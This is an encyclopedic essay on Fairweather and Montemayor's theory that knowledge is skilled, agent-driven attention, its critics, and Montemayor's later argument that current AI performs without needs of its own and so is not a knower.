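# Fairweather and Montemayor's theory of epistemic agency and its application to AI

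## Virtue epistemology and the psychology of attention before 2017

Epistemic agency is the kind of control over how one gains knowledge that earns an agent credit for getting things right. In *Knowledge, Dexterity, and Attention* (2017), Abrol Fairweather and Carlos Montemayor argue that knowledge requires this agency, and that it consists in skilled attention, which need not involve conscious reflection. Both taught at San Francisco State University. Montemayor extended the theory to artificial intelligence. Fairweather died in April 2025, according to the university's *In Memoriam*.

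The 2017 book joins two bodies of work that previously had little connection. Virtue epistemology is a family of philosophical theories that explain knowledge by the knower's good qualities. The psychology of attention and skilled movement, including some Soviet work from decades earlier, describes how people pick out what matters to a task and act on it.

### Luck, ability and credit

Philosophers had often defined knowledge as true belief that the believer is justified in holding. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) showed that this definition fails. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But unknown to Smith, he will get the job himself, and he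 also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he has strong evidence for it, but it would be odd to say that he knows it.

Virtue epistemologists answer that Smith's belief is true for the wrong reason. They hold that knowledge is true belief that a person has because of an intellectual ability. Ernest Sosa, whose work in the early 1980s began the modern movement, compares belief to an archer's shot (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Virtue Epistemology*). A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it manifests the archer's competence, and apt if it hits the target because of that competence. If one gust blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa likewise treats truth as the aim of belief and identifies knowledge with apt belief. Smith reasoned competently and his belief is true, but it is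 not true because of his competence, so it is not knowledge.

This answer also suggests why knowledge should be worth more than a lucky true belief. Linda Zagzebski, another founder of the field, points out that a good cup of coffee is no better because a reliable machine made it. Similarly, reliability alone adds nothing to a belief that is already true. But if knowledge is an achievement, the knower deserves credit that a lucky guesser does not. Credit is central to theories of this kind, and there must be someone to receive it.

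Virtue epistemologists disagree about which qualities are intellectual virtues. Virtue responsibilists, such as Zagzebski, focus on character traits like open-mindedness, conscientiousness and intellectual humility. Virtue reliabilists, such as Sosa and John Greco, include any ability that reliably yields truth, such as sight, memory and simple reasoning. Responsibilists can easily identify the agent's contribution, since an open-minded person wants to hear opposing views and has often had to work at being open-minded. They have more trouble explaining ordinary knowledge, because someone who glances at the window and sees rain knows that it is raining without exercising a trait like humility.

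Reliabilists can easily account for the glance, but they face the opposite difficulty of explaining the agent's part in it. Fairweather and Montemayor observe that sight and memory often succeed with little or no reflection or deliberate intent, so it is hard to say what motivation they involve, if any. The person at the window may have done nothing more than form a belief when light reached the retina. Sosa's account covers every performance that has an aim, including both a ballet and a heartbeat. A healthy heart succeeds because of its competence, but we don't credit the person for each beat. If seeing is like that, reliabilists have identified an ability but no agent who deserves credit for its success.

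### Two reliabilist answers

Smith reasoned well and would have had no belief without that reasoning, so in a sense he reached the truth because of an ability. Greco (2004), in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief*, replies that causal explanations cite only the salient causes, never all of them. Sparks may explain a fire in most places, but not in a welding shop, where sparks fly all day. Borrowing from Joel Feinberg's work on moral blame, Greco says that salience depends mainly on what is abnormal in the situation and on what interests and purposes are in play. In his account, to say that someone knows something is to say that her reliable abilities are an important part of the explanation of why she believes the truth.

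Greco argues that abilities are prominent by default in explanations of true belief, because people rely on one another for information and care who is a dependable source. An unusual feature of a case can make them less prominent. Explaining why Smith's belief came out true requires mentioning the coins in Smith's own pocket, which makes his good reasoning less important to the explanation. Greco compares this to baseball, where Ken Griffey Jr. deserves credit for leaping to catch a long fly ball, but not for a catch he makes when he trips and the ball bounces off his head into his glove.

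Normality and interests vary with context, so the truth of "she knows" does too, and Greco accepts this. Jennifer Lackey raised a harder problem in 2007. A visitor to Chicago asks the first passer-by for the way to the Sears Tower and gets perfect directions. The visitor now knows where the tower is, yet the salient cause of the true belief is the passer-by's knowledge of the city. Sosa replied that the visitor earns partial credit, as a quarterback does for a touchdown pass that shows the whole team's competence. Greco replied that credit for a joint success can go to several people, including those who did less. Lackey answered that any notion of credit loose enough to include the visitor will also include people like Smith, whom the theory is meant to exclude.

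Greco later gave up the salience account. *Greco's explanatory salience contextualism revisited* (2023) gives two reasons: the account cannot handle the case of a driver who happens to look at the only real barn in a district full of barn façades, and no analysis of knowledge in terms of an amount of salience seems to work. The account also leaves a gap concerning agency. Greco did require that a knower's belief come from dispositions she manifests when she is trying to believe the truth, which brings in a motive of sorts. But the notion of salience does not itself include trying, and Fairweather and Montemayor would press this point.

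Sosa calls apt belief by itself animal knowledge. He places the agent one level up, at reflective knowledge, which involves a view of one's own performance. In *Knowing Full Well*, which preceded *Judgment and Agency*, this higher level involves assessing risk. A performance is fully apt only if its success through competence owes enough to the agent's assessment of the chances. An archer who knows which shots to take shows an ability to assess risk that an equally accurate archer who shoots at everything does not.

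*Judgment and Agency* (2015) turns this into a theory of judgment. For Sosa, to judge is to affirm something with the aim of getting it right aptly, and full knowledge requires a second-order grasp that the affirmation will be apt. In his example, a patient taking an eye test keeps reading down the chart after the letters blur, believing the answers are now guesses. Unknown to the patient, the answers on that line are right every year. The patient has a reliable ability and gives true answers, but is not aiming at aptness, and so lacks both judgment and the knowledge that goes with it.

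This gives the knower something to do, but it is unclear whether it fits the glance at the window. A reviewer of *Knowing Full Well* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews noted that Sosa leaves open whether a cognitive mechanism that selects ways of forming beliefs would count as making an assessment, and that much of this selecting is probably unconscious. If such a mechanism counts, "reflective" is a misleading name for what it does. If it does not, most everyday seeing and remembering yields only animal knowledge, and it remains unclear what the agent contributes. Fairweather and Montemayor reject the second-order requirement.

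### Attention as something an agent does

Selective attention is picking out what matters to a task and ignoring the rest, as when someone follows one voice in a noisy room. It is different from the operation that engineers call attention in neural networks. Selective attention is an accomplishment, though it is so ordinary that people can forget this. Someone keeping track of one child on a crowded beach has to find the same small figure again and again among hundreds of others, and few people could explain how they do it.

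The philosopher Wayne Wu argues that attention of this kind is part of every action. An agent nearly always faces many inputs and many possible responses. Someone at a kitchen table sees a cup, a phone and a newspaper, and could lift or push any of them with either hand. To act, the person has to connect one input with one response, so that the sight of the cup guides a reach with the right arm, for example. Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem and argues that attention is the selection that solves it, so attending to the cup means selecting it to guide what one does. The response can also be mental, as when someone recalls a name and settles on one of the many things that could come to mind. The psychologist Alan Allport had already used the phrase "selection for action" in a title in 1987.

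This view appeals to virtue reliabilists because, if noticing that the cup is full involves selecting the cup, the agent has done something without reflecting on her own beliefs. Attention captured by a stimulus is harder to explain. When a loud bang makes everyone turn round, the selection seems to happen to people more than they do it. Plenty of perceptual knowledge starts this way, so a theory that treats all knowledge as the work of agents has to explain how captured attention becomes the agent's own.

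Earlier work on movement includes *Dexterity and Its Development*, which the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein wrote around 1950 and which appeared in English in 1996. Bernstein wanted to understand how a body with far more joints and muscles than most tasks require can complete a task, and complete it again when conditions have changed. Dexterity here means skill in coordinating many partly automatic processes to reach a goal in changing conditions. A cyclist at speed, for example, cannot repeat a stored sequence of movements, because the road and the lean of the bike are never quite the same twice. The cyclist constantly makes small corrections and notices hardly any of them. Fairweather and Montemayor stress the epistemic side of this skill, which is that the cyclist has to keep track of only the relevant facts, since a moment's distraction can cause a fall.

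Soviet psychologists of the activity-theory school, among them Nikolai Dobrynin and Alexei Leontiev, studied the mind as a part of purposeful activity. To involuntary attention, which a loud bang provokes, and voluntary attention, which takes effort, they added postvoluntary attention, which begins with effort and then no longer needs it but remains purposeful. A student may have to make herself open a difficult book, yet thirty pages later she is absorbed in it without effort and still doing what she set out to do. Drawing on a 2010 chapter by Yuri Dormashev about the experience of flow, Fairweather and Montemayor trace the idea to Bernstein and treat postvoluntary attention as a dexterity of the mind.

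So psychology had a well-described example of conduct that is effortless and largely automatic, yet still the agent's own. It is less clear whether the example extends to ordinary perception. The student and the practised musician acquired their skills through voluntary effort, which is one natural reason to credit them with what they later do effortlessly. People don't remember practising how to see rain, so the comparison with expertise does not by itself show that ordinary perception shares the feature that earns the expert credit.

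### The papers of 2014

The first attempt to bring the two literatures together was Fairweather and Montemayor's chapter *Epistemic Dexterity* (2014), which draws on the early twentieth-century philosopher Frank Ramsey. Ramsey proposed that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desires behind the action. His example was a chicken that has learned to avoid a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars serves the chicken's purposes exactly when they are poisonous, so the chicken believes that they are poisonous. Ramsey also held that knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable process.

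The chapter combines the two ideas and applies them to knowledge rather than truth. A disposition counts as a virtue if it reliably satisfies the agent's desires as a knower, chiefly the desire to believe what is true. This account involves a desire in the agent, causal facts that hold whatever the agent desires, and a success that the desire and the facts together bring about. The success is attributable to the agent because it satisfies the agent's desire, and it is more than luck because the agent's ability and the facts produce it reliably. The interests of the person giving credit, which are so important in Greco's account, play no role.

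Fairweather and Montemayor allow the "desire" to be an unconscious inclination. They support this with an experiment on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. The psychologists Stöttinger and Perner (2006) showed people two groups of lines with open or closed brackets at the ends and asked which "gang" they would fight. People chose the lines that looked smaller, but the illusion did not affect their grasping movements. The same person, looking at the same lines, thus had an unreliable conscious ability and a reliable unconscious one. Fairweather and Montemayor conclude in the chapter that the abilities behind knowledge should be "motor control-like", meaning stable and unaffected by irrelevant factors such as which group a person would rather fight.

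The experimental support has weakened since. In 2016 Karl Kopiske and colleagues published a multi-laboratory study of another size illusion, the Ebbinghaus illusion, and found that it affected grasping about as much as it affected judgment. The philosophical claim can probably survive without the grasping hand, since people do many things accurately that they cannot describe. It does need other examples, and the chapter's best one is syntax. Children master the grammar of a language without reflecting on it, and the result is hardly primitive. The chapter uses the case against the complaint that its standard is too low because every animal that finds its way about would meet it. (It is also quite happy to say that such animals know things.)

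A more troubling objection is that motor control belongs to parts of a person and so cannot earn the person any credit. The chapter replies that the relevant abilities represent the world for the whole organism and work together with its other abilities, a requirement that Greco also imposes and calls cognitive integration. Integration seems the right place to look for the agent, but the chapter assumes it and says little about what it consists in.

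In *Success, minimal agency and epistemic virtue*, Montemayor (2014) challenges the view that knowledge requires reflection, and describes a trade-off. The more minimal the agency that knowledge involves, the less plausible it is that knowledge also requires reflection, but richer agency makes the resulting "virtue" less relevant to knowledge. If reflection belongs to choosing actions rather than controlling movement, it is separate from the apt belief that Sosa calls animal knowledge. If it instead influences the processes that form beliefs, Montemayor argues, it either introduces errors or makes no difference to whether one knows.

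The second half of that argument is a strong claim. People who recheck a long sum are reflecting on their own performance, and they often catch mistakes. A defender of Sosa could also grant that most seeing and remembering doesn't involve reflection, but reply that reflection was only meant to distinguish the better grade of knowledge from the ordinary one.

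## The 2017 theory of knowledge as skilled attention

In their book, Fairweather and Montemayor try to explain how a person's separate abilities work together so that what the abilities achieve counts as her own success. Their 2014 chapter had assumed such an account. Epistemologists usually describe a knower's mind in terms of beliefs and other attitudes towards statements that can be true or false. Fairweather and Montemayor start from attention instead, and call this change the attentional turn. They also think that the agency people show in knowing is continuous with the agency they show whenever they pick something out and deal with it. Because they see this kind of agency everywhere in mental life, they think epistemologists should stop debating whether knowledge requires agency and ask which form it requires.

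### The argument from attention

Fairweather and Montemayor hold that people's reliable ways of finding things out depend on selective attention, and that selective attention is something a person does for a reason or purpose. They conclude that even basic perception and memory manifest agency when they succeed.

Mohan Matthen, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who reviewed the book in 2017, thinks Fairweather and Montemayor have a kind of search in mind. Someone who has lost her keys attends to one part of the room after another until she finds them. She can go through her memories of a colleague in the same way to work out how he will behave. She can also learn that there is no largest prime number by attending to each step of the proof in turn.

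The first premise assumes that people have reliable ways of finding things out. Some philosophers, known as epistemic situationists, doubt this because experiments show irrelevant details leading people astray. In a famous experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, many people who had read about a politically active woman called Linda judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible. Fairweather and Montemayor reply, as Matthen reports, that the shortcuts behind such mistakes work well in the situations people normally meet. Matthen points out that this reply makes people's reasoning depend on facts about their surroundings that they may not know. A reliabilist can accept this, since reliabilism never required people to know why their abilities work.

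The second premise fits the search for keys better than it fits a loud bang. Someone who turns round at a bang then looks for its source, and that search has a purpose, but she already knew there had been a bang. The thin notion of motivation that Fairweather and Montemayor take from the philosophers Iris Murdoch and Imogen Dickie helps here. They treat the motives behind knowledge as closer to needs and desires than to intentions, and as directed at the world, without requiring introspection. A standing need to keep track of danger might then be purpose enough. This would save the premise, but the agency involved would be very slight.

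The premises also don't establish the conclusion. Seeing depends on blood supply to the eyes, but nobody would call what a person sees an achievement of her circulation. Fairweather and Montemayor therefore have to show that the person herself does the selecting, even though much of it is automatic, and that she succeeds because of it.

### Integration instead of reflection

When a driver is looking for a turning called Mill Lane, her eyes jump from sign to sign several times a second. She chooses hardly any of these movements, but they would be different if she were looking for a petrol station. Fairweather and Montemayor argue that a conscious state, such as an easily accessible belief about the point of what one is doing, typically causes automatic processes like these and makes sense of them. Automaticity can even be a sign that the agent deserves credit. Someone who has driven for years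 and changes gear without thinking has at least as much control of the car as a learner who has to think about each change.

Fairweather and Montemayor distinguish the separate mechanisms that process information, the abilities people use to assess things (such as reflecting or asking questions), and the abilities that integrate all of these to serve a goal. They locate agency in the integration. According to Matthen's account of their fourth chapter, the test of control is whether a process responds to the subject's aims.

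That test is rather easy to pass. A runner's heart passes it, since it speeds up because she has decided to run, but we don't give her credit for the extra beats. In 2014 Fairweather and Montemayor required that the relevant abilities represent the world for the whole organism, which would exclude the heart. The 2017 account seems to need the same restriction.

Sosa had located agency at a higher level, in a person's grasp of her own performance. Fairweather and Montemayor say they accept most of his account of judgment, but they reject this claim. They argue that two processes can be integrated without either being about the other. Integration requires "relations of influence and control between them, but not meta-representation". When someone sees a kerb and lengthens her stride, for example, seeing controls walking, and no further state has to represent the seeing. They add that people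 mostly attend to things outside themselves, and that introspection often makes a performance worse. They also follow Elizabeth Anscombe in holding that people can know what they are doing without consciously reflecting on it.

The claim about introspection is most convincing for practised skills, such as Fairweather and Montemayor's own examples of sport, climbing and playing an instrument. It is less convincing for something like a long sum. But the theory allows reflection. Checking one's own work can be one of the processes that an agent integrates, and Fairweather and Montemayor need only deny that all knowledge involves reflection.

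The importance of integration in the theory raises the question of whether there is any agent besides the integrated processes. The philosopher Jonardon Ganeri published *Attention, Not Self* in the same year as Fairweather and Montemayor's book. Drawing on fifth-century Buddhist philosophy written in Pāli, he explains much of the mind by attention and denies that a self is the uncaused author of what people do. In *Review of Attention, Not Self by Jonardon Ganeri* (2019), Montemayor and Fairweather welcomed the role he gives to attention. They objected, however, that knowledge still requires a "minimal" agent, one that causes its own successes and controls its thinking without having to introspect, because reliable processes alone are not enough. In an example philosophers discuss, a surgeon puts a device in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him, and the device makes his beliefs about the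 temperature always right. The process is reliable, but the success hardly seems to be his.

Ganeri (2019), in *Reply to Carlos Montemayor & Abrol Fairweather*, accepts the minimal agent and agrees that integration is a better model of agency than second-order states. He rejects describing agency as the exercise of an agent's abilities, because he thinks this implies an agent who exists independently of them. He holds that the agent consists of particular mental items, suitably integrated. Either side can say that Mr Truetemp lacks knowledge because his device is not integrated with the rest of his thinking, so their disagreement makes little difference to who knows what. It does affect who gets the credit, which on Ganeri's view goes to a pattern of mental activity, not to a separate agent. In their exchange, neither side says how much integration is enough. Mr Truetemp might learn about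 his device and come to rely on it as people rely on a watch, and it is hard to say when its successes would count as his.

### Epistemic Ramsey success

Second, Fairweather and Montemayor have to show that the knower succeeds because of her attention. To do this, they develop Ramsey's idea, which they had adopted in 2014, that the truth of a belief is tied to the success of acting on it. For example, if people want milk and go to the fridge because they believe there is milk in it, they will get milk if and only if the belief is true.

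This does not yet explain knowledge, because a lucky true belief also gets people what they want. Fairweather and Montemayor therefore define an epistemic Ramsey success by adding a condition on how the success comes about. Roughly, a belief has positive standing if acting on it, together with some desire, would satisfy that desire, and the satisfaction would be due to the agent's integrated abilities for dealing with the world. As in the 2014 account, the main desire behind knowledge is for the truth, and this desire must be satisfied reliably, so that it could not easily have gone unsatisfied.

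Suppose a nurse wants to take the number 38 bus to the hospital. She looks at the number on the front of each bus and ignores the colours and advertisements. She sees a 38, gets on, and arrives. She found out which bus it was, as she wanted to, because she can tell one number from another and was using that ability for this purpose. If a 73 had come, she would have seen that it was a 73 and not got on.

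Now suppose the bus's display jammed at 38 last week, and by chance the depot has sent this bus out on route 38 today. The nurse looks just as carefully, correctly believes that this is the 38, and gets to the hospital. But she would have boarded with the same confidence if the bus had been going to the airport. Her attention did not enable her to tell the right bus from a wrong one, so this is not an epistemic Ramsey success and she does not know that the bus is the 38.

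Greco would have asked whether the nurse's ability was salient enough in the explanation of her true belief, and for him salience depends partly on people's interests. In one of his examples, a gambler picks winning horses. His friends want tips and say that he knows which horse will win, while his wife worries about money and says that he doesn't. Greco also mentions a car crash that the police blame on speed and city planners blame on a badly designed road. Fairweather and Montemayor think these cases differ. The speed and the road were both real causes of the crash, and a judge could sensibly ask which mattered more. In the gambler's case they find only the friends' eagerness and the wife's reluctance. They deny that he knows, because luck would explain his winning just as well. Salience in Greco's sense can also be unrelated to what the agent was trying to do, which is a defect in a theory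 about credit.

On this point their account is an improvement, since whether the nurse knows which bus she is on should not depend on who is asking. It is less successful as an analysis of "because of", since the definition requires that success be due to the agent's abilities, which is the relation that needed explaining. And in the jammed-display case her abilities worked perfectly. Her belief falls short of knowledge because it could so easily have been false. Fairweather and Montemayor acknowledge Duncan Pritchard's 2012 argument that excluding luck is a separate requirement, which virtue epistemology cannot meet on its own. They answer that beliefs formed through reliable abilities could not easily have been false. But reading the number on the front is a reliable way of telling buses apart in most towns, so they would have to describe the nurse's ability more narrowly, as reading displays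 that work, and then explain why that is the right description. In the book they say that they will not defend necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge at any length.

### Assertion, retraction and curiosity

Fairweather and Montemayor propose that knowers aim to be in a position to assert something properly. This aim is more specific than a desire for truth, which may seem odd to attribute to every knower, since nobody wants to memorise the phone book (an example Matthen borrows from Stewart Cohen). People spend much of their waking lives telling one another things, and they are mostly good at it. They quickly notice small cues about what a listener already knows and what she is asking, without deliberating. Conversation involves many robust abilities that the experiments on odd puzzles leave out, which is also part of the reply to the situationists.

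Assertion also connects knowledge with the way attention opens and closes an inquiry. Say a man at the bus stop asks the nurse whether the 38 has gone. She looks down the road, sees nothing and answers that it has, which settles the question for both of them. Then she notices the bus behind a lorry and takes her answer back, and this reopens the question. To do this well, she has to stay alert to whatever bears on what she said and ignore the rest of the traffic.

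Sosa describes a patient who reads the bottom line of an eye chart correctly while believing that the answers are guesses. Fairweather and Montemayor could use the aim of assertion to deny that this patient has knowledge, without requiring any second-order grasp. A patient who is only guessing is not trying to tell the optician what the letters are, and so lacks the relevant motive. Assertion fits less well with Fairweather and Montemayor's earlier willingness to say that animals know things. They draw on research into animal communication, and an alarm call is perhaps something like an assertion. But an animal that silently finds its way home seems to know the way without trying to tell anyone.

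Curiosity can motivate inquiry even when there is nobody to tell. Fairweather and Montemayor treat it as a source of achievements in its own right and name three abilities involved in satisfying it well: reliable halting, responsible halting and virtuous insensitivity. A person's curiosity is satisfied when she reaches an answer she could properly assert. As the names suggest, someone halts reliably if she tends to stop inquiring when she has the right answer, and responsibly if she does not stop before she has done enough to earn it. A person can do one without the other. A man wondering whether the chemist opens on Sundays halts reliably but not responsibly if he believes the first website he finds, which happens never to be wrong. If his sister checks two directories, she may halt responsibly but with the wrong answer, because both have copied the same out-of-date list.

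Virtuous insensitivity means reliably ignoring information that is irrelevant to the question at hand. Fairweather and Montemayor accept the image of curiosity as a spotlight, but they argue that curiosity works mainly by excluding information. Someone looking for the opening hours on a chemist's door, for example, has to ignore the other information there to find them.

Fairweather and Montemayor's theory is about satisfied curiosity. Ross, in *The Virtue of Curiosity*, asks what makes curiosity itself a good trait. He argues that it must be discerning, timely and exacting, and must come from valuing knowledge for its own sake. A person can have this virtue whether or not she reliably gets her answers. An astronomer who spends her life on a question that is still unanswered when she dies would have it, though she achieves nothing on that question by Fairweather and Montemayor's measure.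 The two accounts are compatible because Ross evaluates the inquirer, while Fairweather and Montemayor evaluate what she achieves.

Matthen objects to the claim that attention and belief come with any norms. In a passage he quotes, Fairweather and Montemayor write that any cognitive system with selective attention is "answerable to an internal norm", which they connect with its current aims. He replies that if he wanted to find out someone's bank balance, hacking into her computer might be the best way to do it, but that this would give him no reason to hack. It would merely be a fact that hacking would work. I think the objection is right about reasons but doesn't undermine the idea of credit. People can admire a burglar's skill with locks while disapproving of the burglary. Fairweather and Montemayor need only that kind of assessment for their claim that knowledge is a creditable achievement.

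### Mika's examination and Carrie's judgment

Matthen called the book excellent, but he mainly doubts that the knower's abilities should come first. For example, a laboratory technician named Mika looks at a urine sample through a microscope and reports a high level of red blood cells. One could say she knows this because she is skilled and experienced and acted accordingly, or because she examined this sample meticulously. Matthen gives the second answer, as most epistemologists traditionally would have. A doctor may decide whether to trust Mika's report based on how well she usually works, but Matthen thinks this has no bearing on whether she knows this time.

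He grants that the small movements with which she focuses the microscope can be her own actions, although she does not choose each one. But he separates them from her intentions, such as bringing the sample into focus, and argues that rationality belongs to the intentions. Her method consists of rules that anyone could state and use to evaluate this examination. He says the same of Johnna, a gifted logician. People judge each of her proofs on its merits, and her gift does not make a bad proof better.

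For Fairweather and Montemayor, an epistemic Ramsey success must be due to the knower's skill. If Mika glances at the slide while thinking about lunch and happens to be right, she does not know, because she has not used her skill. They and Matthen will therefore usually agree about cases, but they disagree about the order of explanation. Fairweather and Montemayor, like other virtue theorists, explain what is good about a belief by what is good about the believer, while Matthen thinks a technician is good because she carries out good examinations. A trainee who follows the protocol perfectly on her first day makes his order look more natural. Fairweather and Montemayor would have to reply that her success is due to older abilities, such as seeing well and following instructions.

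Carrie, a harder case, is an excellent judge of character, but neither she nor anyone else can say how she does it. She sees that Harry is honest when others have misread him, but she also wrongly insists that Thomas is very brave. Matthen stipulates that the same power produced both judgments. He concludes that this power explains why she is so often right but cannot settle whether she knows that Harry is honest.

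Carrie's mistake about Thomas does not by itself refute the theory, since good eyesight also misleads people sometimes and they still know most of what they see. But when eyesight fails, we can usually say why, for example because the light was poor or the object was too far away. Fairweather and Montemayor discuss the masking of dispositions, in which something prevents a disposition from showing itself, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. If Carrie's admiration for Thomas masks her ability, then the error does not come from the ability, and her judgment of Harry can still count as knowledge. Psychologists would have to find out whether this is so. Matthen's objection stands until someone can tell the good cases from the bad ones without checking who turned out to be honest.

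### Irrelevance and hidden processes

The frame problem arose when researchers in early artificial intelligence tried to write down what a reasoner must assume. Matthen takes an example from Murray Shanahan. A program has rules stating that painting an object changes its colour and that moving it changes its position. If someone moves a white cup to the garden, the program cannot determine the cup's colour, because it has no rule stating that moving things leaves their colour unchanged, and it may search its data in vain. People can answer at once, which Fairweather and Montemayor attribute to virtuous insensitivity, meaning that a person does not consider the countless things that don't matter.

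Matthen replies that in this case ignoring the irrelevant seems to come down to a rule: if nobody has told you that moving something changes its colour, assume that it doesn't. The rule fails when someone moves the cup into a tank of paint, and Matthen doubts that following it is a virtue or yields knowledge. Fairweather and Montemayor offer more than this rule, since they hold that an agent's needs, interests and motives make a vast amount of information irrelevant to what she is doing. Someone who wants to know the cup's colour can ignore its price. But that aim doesn't determine whether she should think about paint, so she still needs a way to recognise which facts about the garden matter.

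Seager writes in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism* that the technical problem of representing what stays the same has a solution, but the wider problem of detecting what is relevant is still open. He develops Ronald de Sousa's suggestion that emotions solve the wider problem for people by quickly drawing their attention to what matters. That suggestion offers a mechanism, while "virtuous insensitivity" only names the ability that a mechanism would have to explain. Naming the ability may be enough for the theory of knowledge, since one can credit a fielder with a catch without knowing how the brain predicts where a ball will land, but it doesn't solve the frame problem.

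In their exchange with Ganeri, Montemayor and Fairweather speak of attention's insensitivity to "defeaters and distractors". A defeater is information that undermines one's grounds for a belief. Ignoring a misleading defeater can be sensible, but a person who reliably ignores genuine ones is dogmatic. Whether an insensitivity is virtuous therefore depends on what the person ignores, not only on her aims.

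Matthen also complains that Fairweather and Montemayor neglect connectionist accounts of the mind, which explain thinking by networks of simple units that learn by changing the strengths of their connections. A person cannot attend to such a process as it runs or evaluate it step by step. Any reasons she gives afterwards may have nothing to do with how she reached her conclusion. Matthen holds that these processes are outside the agent's control, even in the relaxed sense that requires only that they respond to her aims.

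The complaint is a strong objection to the picture of reasoning as attention to one step after another, because much human reasoning may not have such steps. It is weaker against the claim about control, because a process can be hidden from a person and still respond to her aims. People cannot observe themselves working out the grammar of a sentence, yet they do it to understand what someone has said. Fairweather and Montemayor had used knowledge of syntax as a model of a hidden but sophisticated ability. Carrie, too, presumably looks for different things when asked whether Harry is honest than when asked whether he is frightened.

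In *Inferential Integrity and Attention* (2019), Montemayor set a stricter standard for inference. He argued that an inference responds to reasons only if it is available for the person making it to assess, and that attention makes it available even when she has no conscious experience of it. This concedes part of Matthen's point. If nothing in Carrie's thinking is available to her in this way, she may have an ability to read people, but she is not inferring anything about Harry when she uses it.

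## What a machine would need to be a knower, according to Montemayor in 2023

In 2017 Fairweather and Montemayor tied knowledge to an agent who picks things out for her own purposes. In *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Montemayor asks whether a machine could be such an agent. He thinks no existing machine is one, but a future machine might be. In his view, that machine would have to have needs, though it would not have to be conscious.

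### Needs and intelligence

Montemayor holds that an agent is intelligent if she satisfies her own needs and does so because of her abilities, not because of luck or someone else's control. He calls this autonomy. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Montemayor adds the condition that the goals be the agent's own because tree ferns seem to meet Legg and Hutter's definition, having thrived in difficult places for much longer than people have.

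Montemayor describes four kinds of needs. Biological needs include staying healthy, and emotional needs guide an agent's dealings with other people. Knowledge mostly involves the other two kinds. An agent with representational needs has to model its surroundings accurately enough to act in them, and one with rational needs has to have consistent reasons for what it does and be able to give them to others. Bees have representational needs, but a fern doesn't seem to, even though it has to stay alive. In the AITEC Podcast's *#2 Carlos Montemayor*, he counts bees as intelligent navigators, whether or not they experience anything, because they attend to the right cues and can dance to show other bees where food is.

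A need is more than a goal that someone could write down. Montemayor borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a woman's great ambition is to reach the top of Everest and her AI flies her there by helicopter. The AI has achieved the stated goal, but she wanted to climb the mountain herself. Montemayor thinks that intelligent agents rank their needs and use the ranking to decide which problems are worth their attention. He considers choosing problems at least as important to intelligence as solving them.

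### Equal performance without needs

Montemayor's main distinction is between two kinds of intelligence. An extensionally equivalent intelligence (EEI) performs at least as well as a person but has no motivations or needs of its own. An intensionally equivalent intelligence (IEI) succeeds because it attends to things to satisfy its own cognitive needs. He thinks current AI is EEI at best.

Suppose a hospital buys an image classifier that reads urine slides as accurately as Mika, the technician in Matthen's example. Mika looks at a slide because she needs to find out what is in the sample. She attends to the cells, ignores a scratch on the glass and stops when she has her answer. The classifier turns the brightness of each pixel into a score and reports a high level of red blood cells if the score passes a threshold an engineer chose. On Montemayor's account, the classifier is an EEI. In the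 terms of the 2017 theory, Mika's success satisfies her own desire through her own abilities. The classifier's success satisfies the hospital's desire, so the classifier, like a healthy heart, is reliable but not a candidate for credit.

Montemayor sometimes supports the distinction with examples of machines' mistakes. When Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis asked Google when the first bridge was built, for a book they published in 2019, the top result described the first iron bridge, which was built thousands of years after the first bridge. Image classifiers have recognised dogs by the grass behind them. Such mistakes suggest that a system is not keeping track of what its users care about. But these mistakes can't be what makes a system an EEI, since an EEI may by definition make fewer mistakes than a person. Even if engineers stopped the classifier from relying on grass, Montemayor would still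 deny that it was looking for dogs.

### Attention in neural networks

Language models contain an operation called attention, which might seem to show that they do attend to things. It is the central component of the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, the language model that Montemayor discusses. For each word or part of a word, the network computes three lists of numbers, known as a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the word it is processing with the keys of the words it can draw on, and uses the results to mix those words' values:

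softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Here Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key. QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of query and key, which is higher the more closely the two match. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with d. Softmax then turns each query's scores into positive weights that add up to one. Take the word "it" in "The technician kept the slide because it was clear". If the scaled scores for "slide", "technician" and "kept" were 2, 1 and 0, and the other words had no weight, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new representation of "it" would therefore draw mostly on "slide".

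Montemayor grants that this resembles attention. He objects to the name because, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has argued, giving part of a program a psychological name encourages people to assume it does what the name describes. She calls such labels "wishful mnemonics". In psychology, attention serves an agent who needs something. The formula weights inputs by computed similarity, and nothing in it corresponds to a need. GPT-3 also learned from text that people wrote to meet their own needs, and it answers questions that other people have chosen. He thinks GPT-3 would not be attending even if its internal states represented the world.

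Montemayor is right that the shared name "attention" is no evidence that language models attend. But the formula describes only one component, and a description of a single brain cell wouldn't mention needs either, so the formula doesn't settle whether a whole system could have them.

### Boghossian and the agency-first condition

Knowers also have to draw conclusions. Montemayor proposes an agency-first account, in which a process counts as an inference only if an epistemic agent has cognitive control over it. He identifies this control with attention and calls the result inferential attention. His account is an alternative to the view, held by some philosophers, that only conscious reasoning can justify a conclusion. The condition excludes the processing in a person's retina, which she doesn't control, but it includes much that she does without being aware of it, as well as bad inferences.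 In experiments he cites, racial bias led people to mistake hand tools for guns, and he holds people responsible for such inferences even though the bias works unconsciously.

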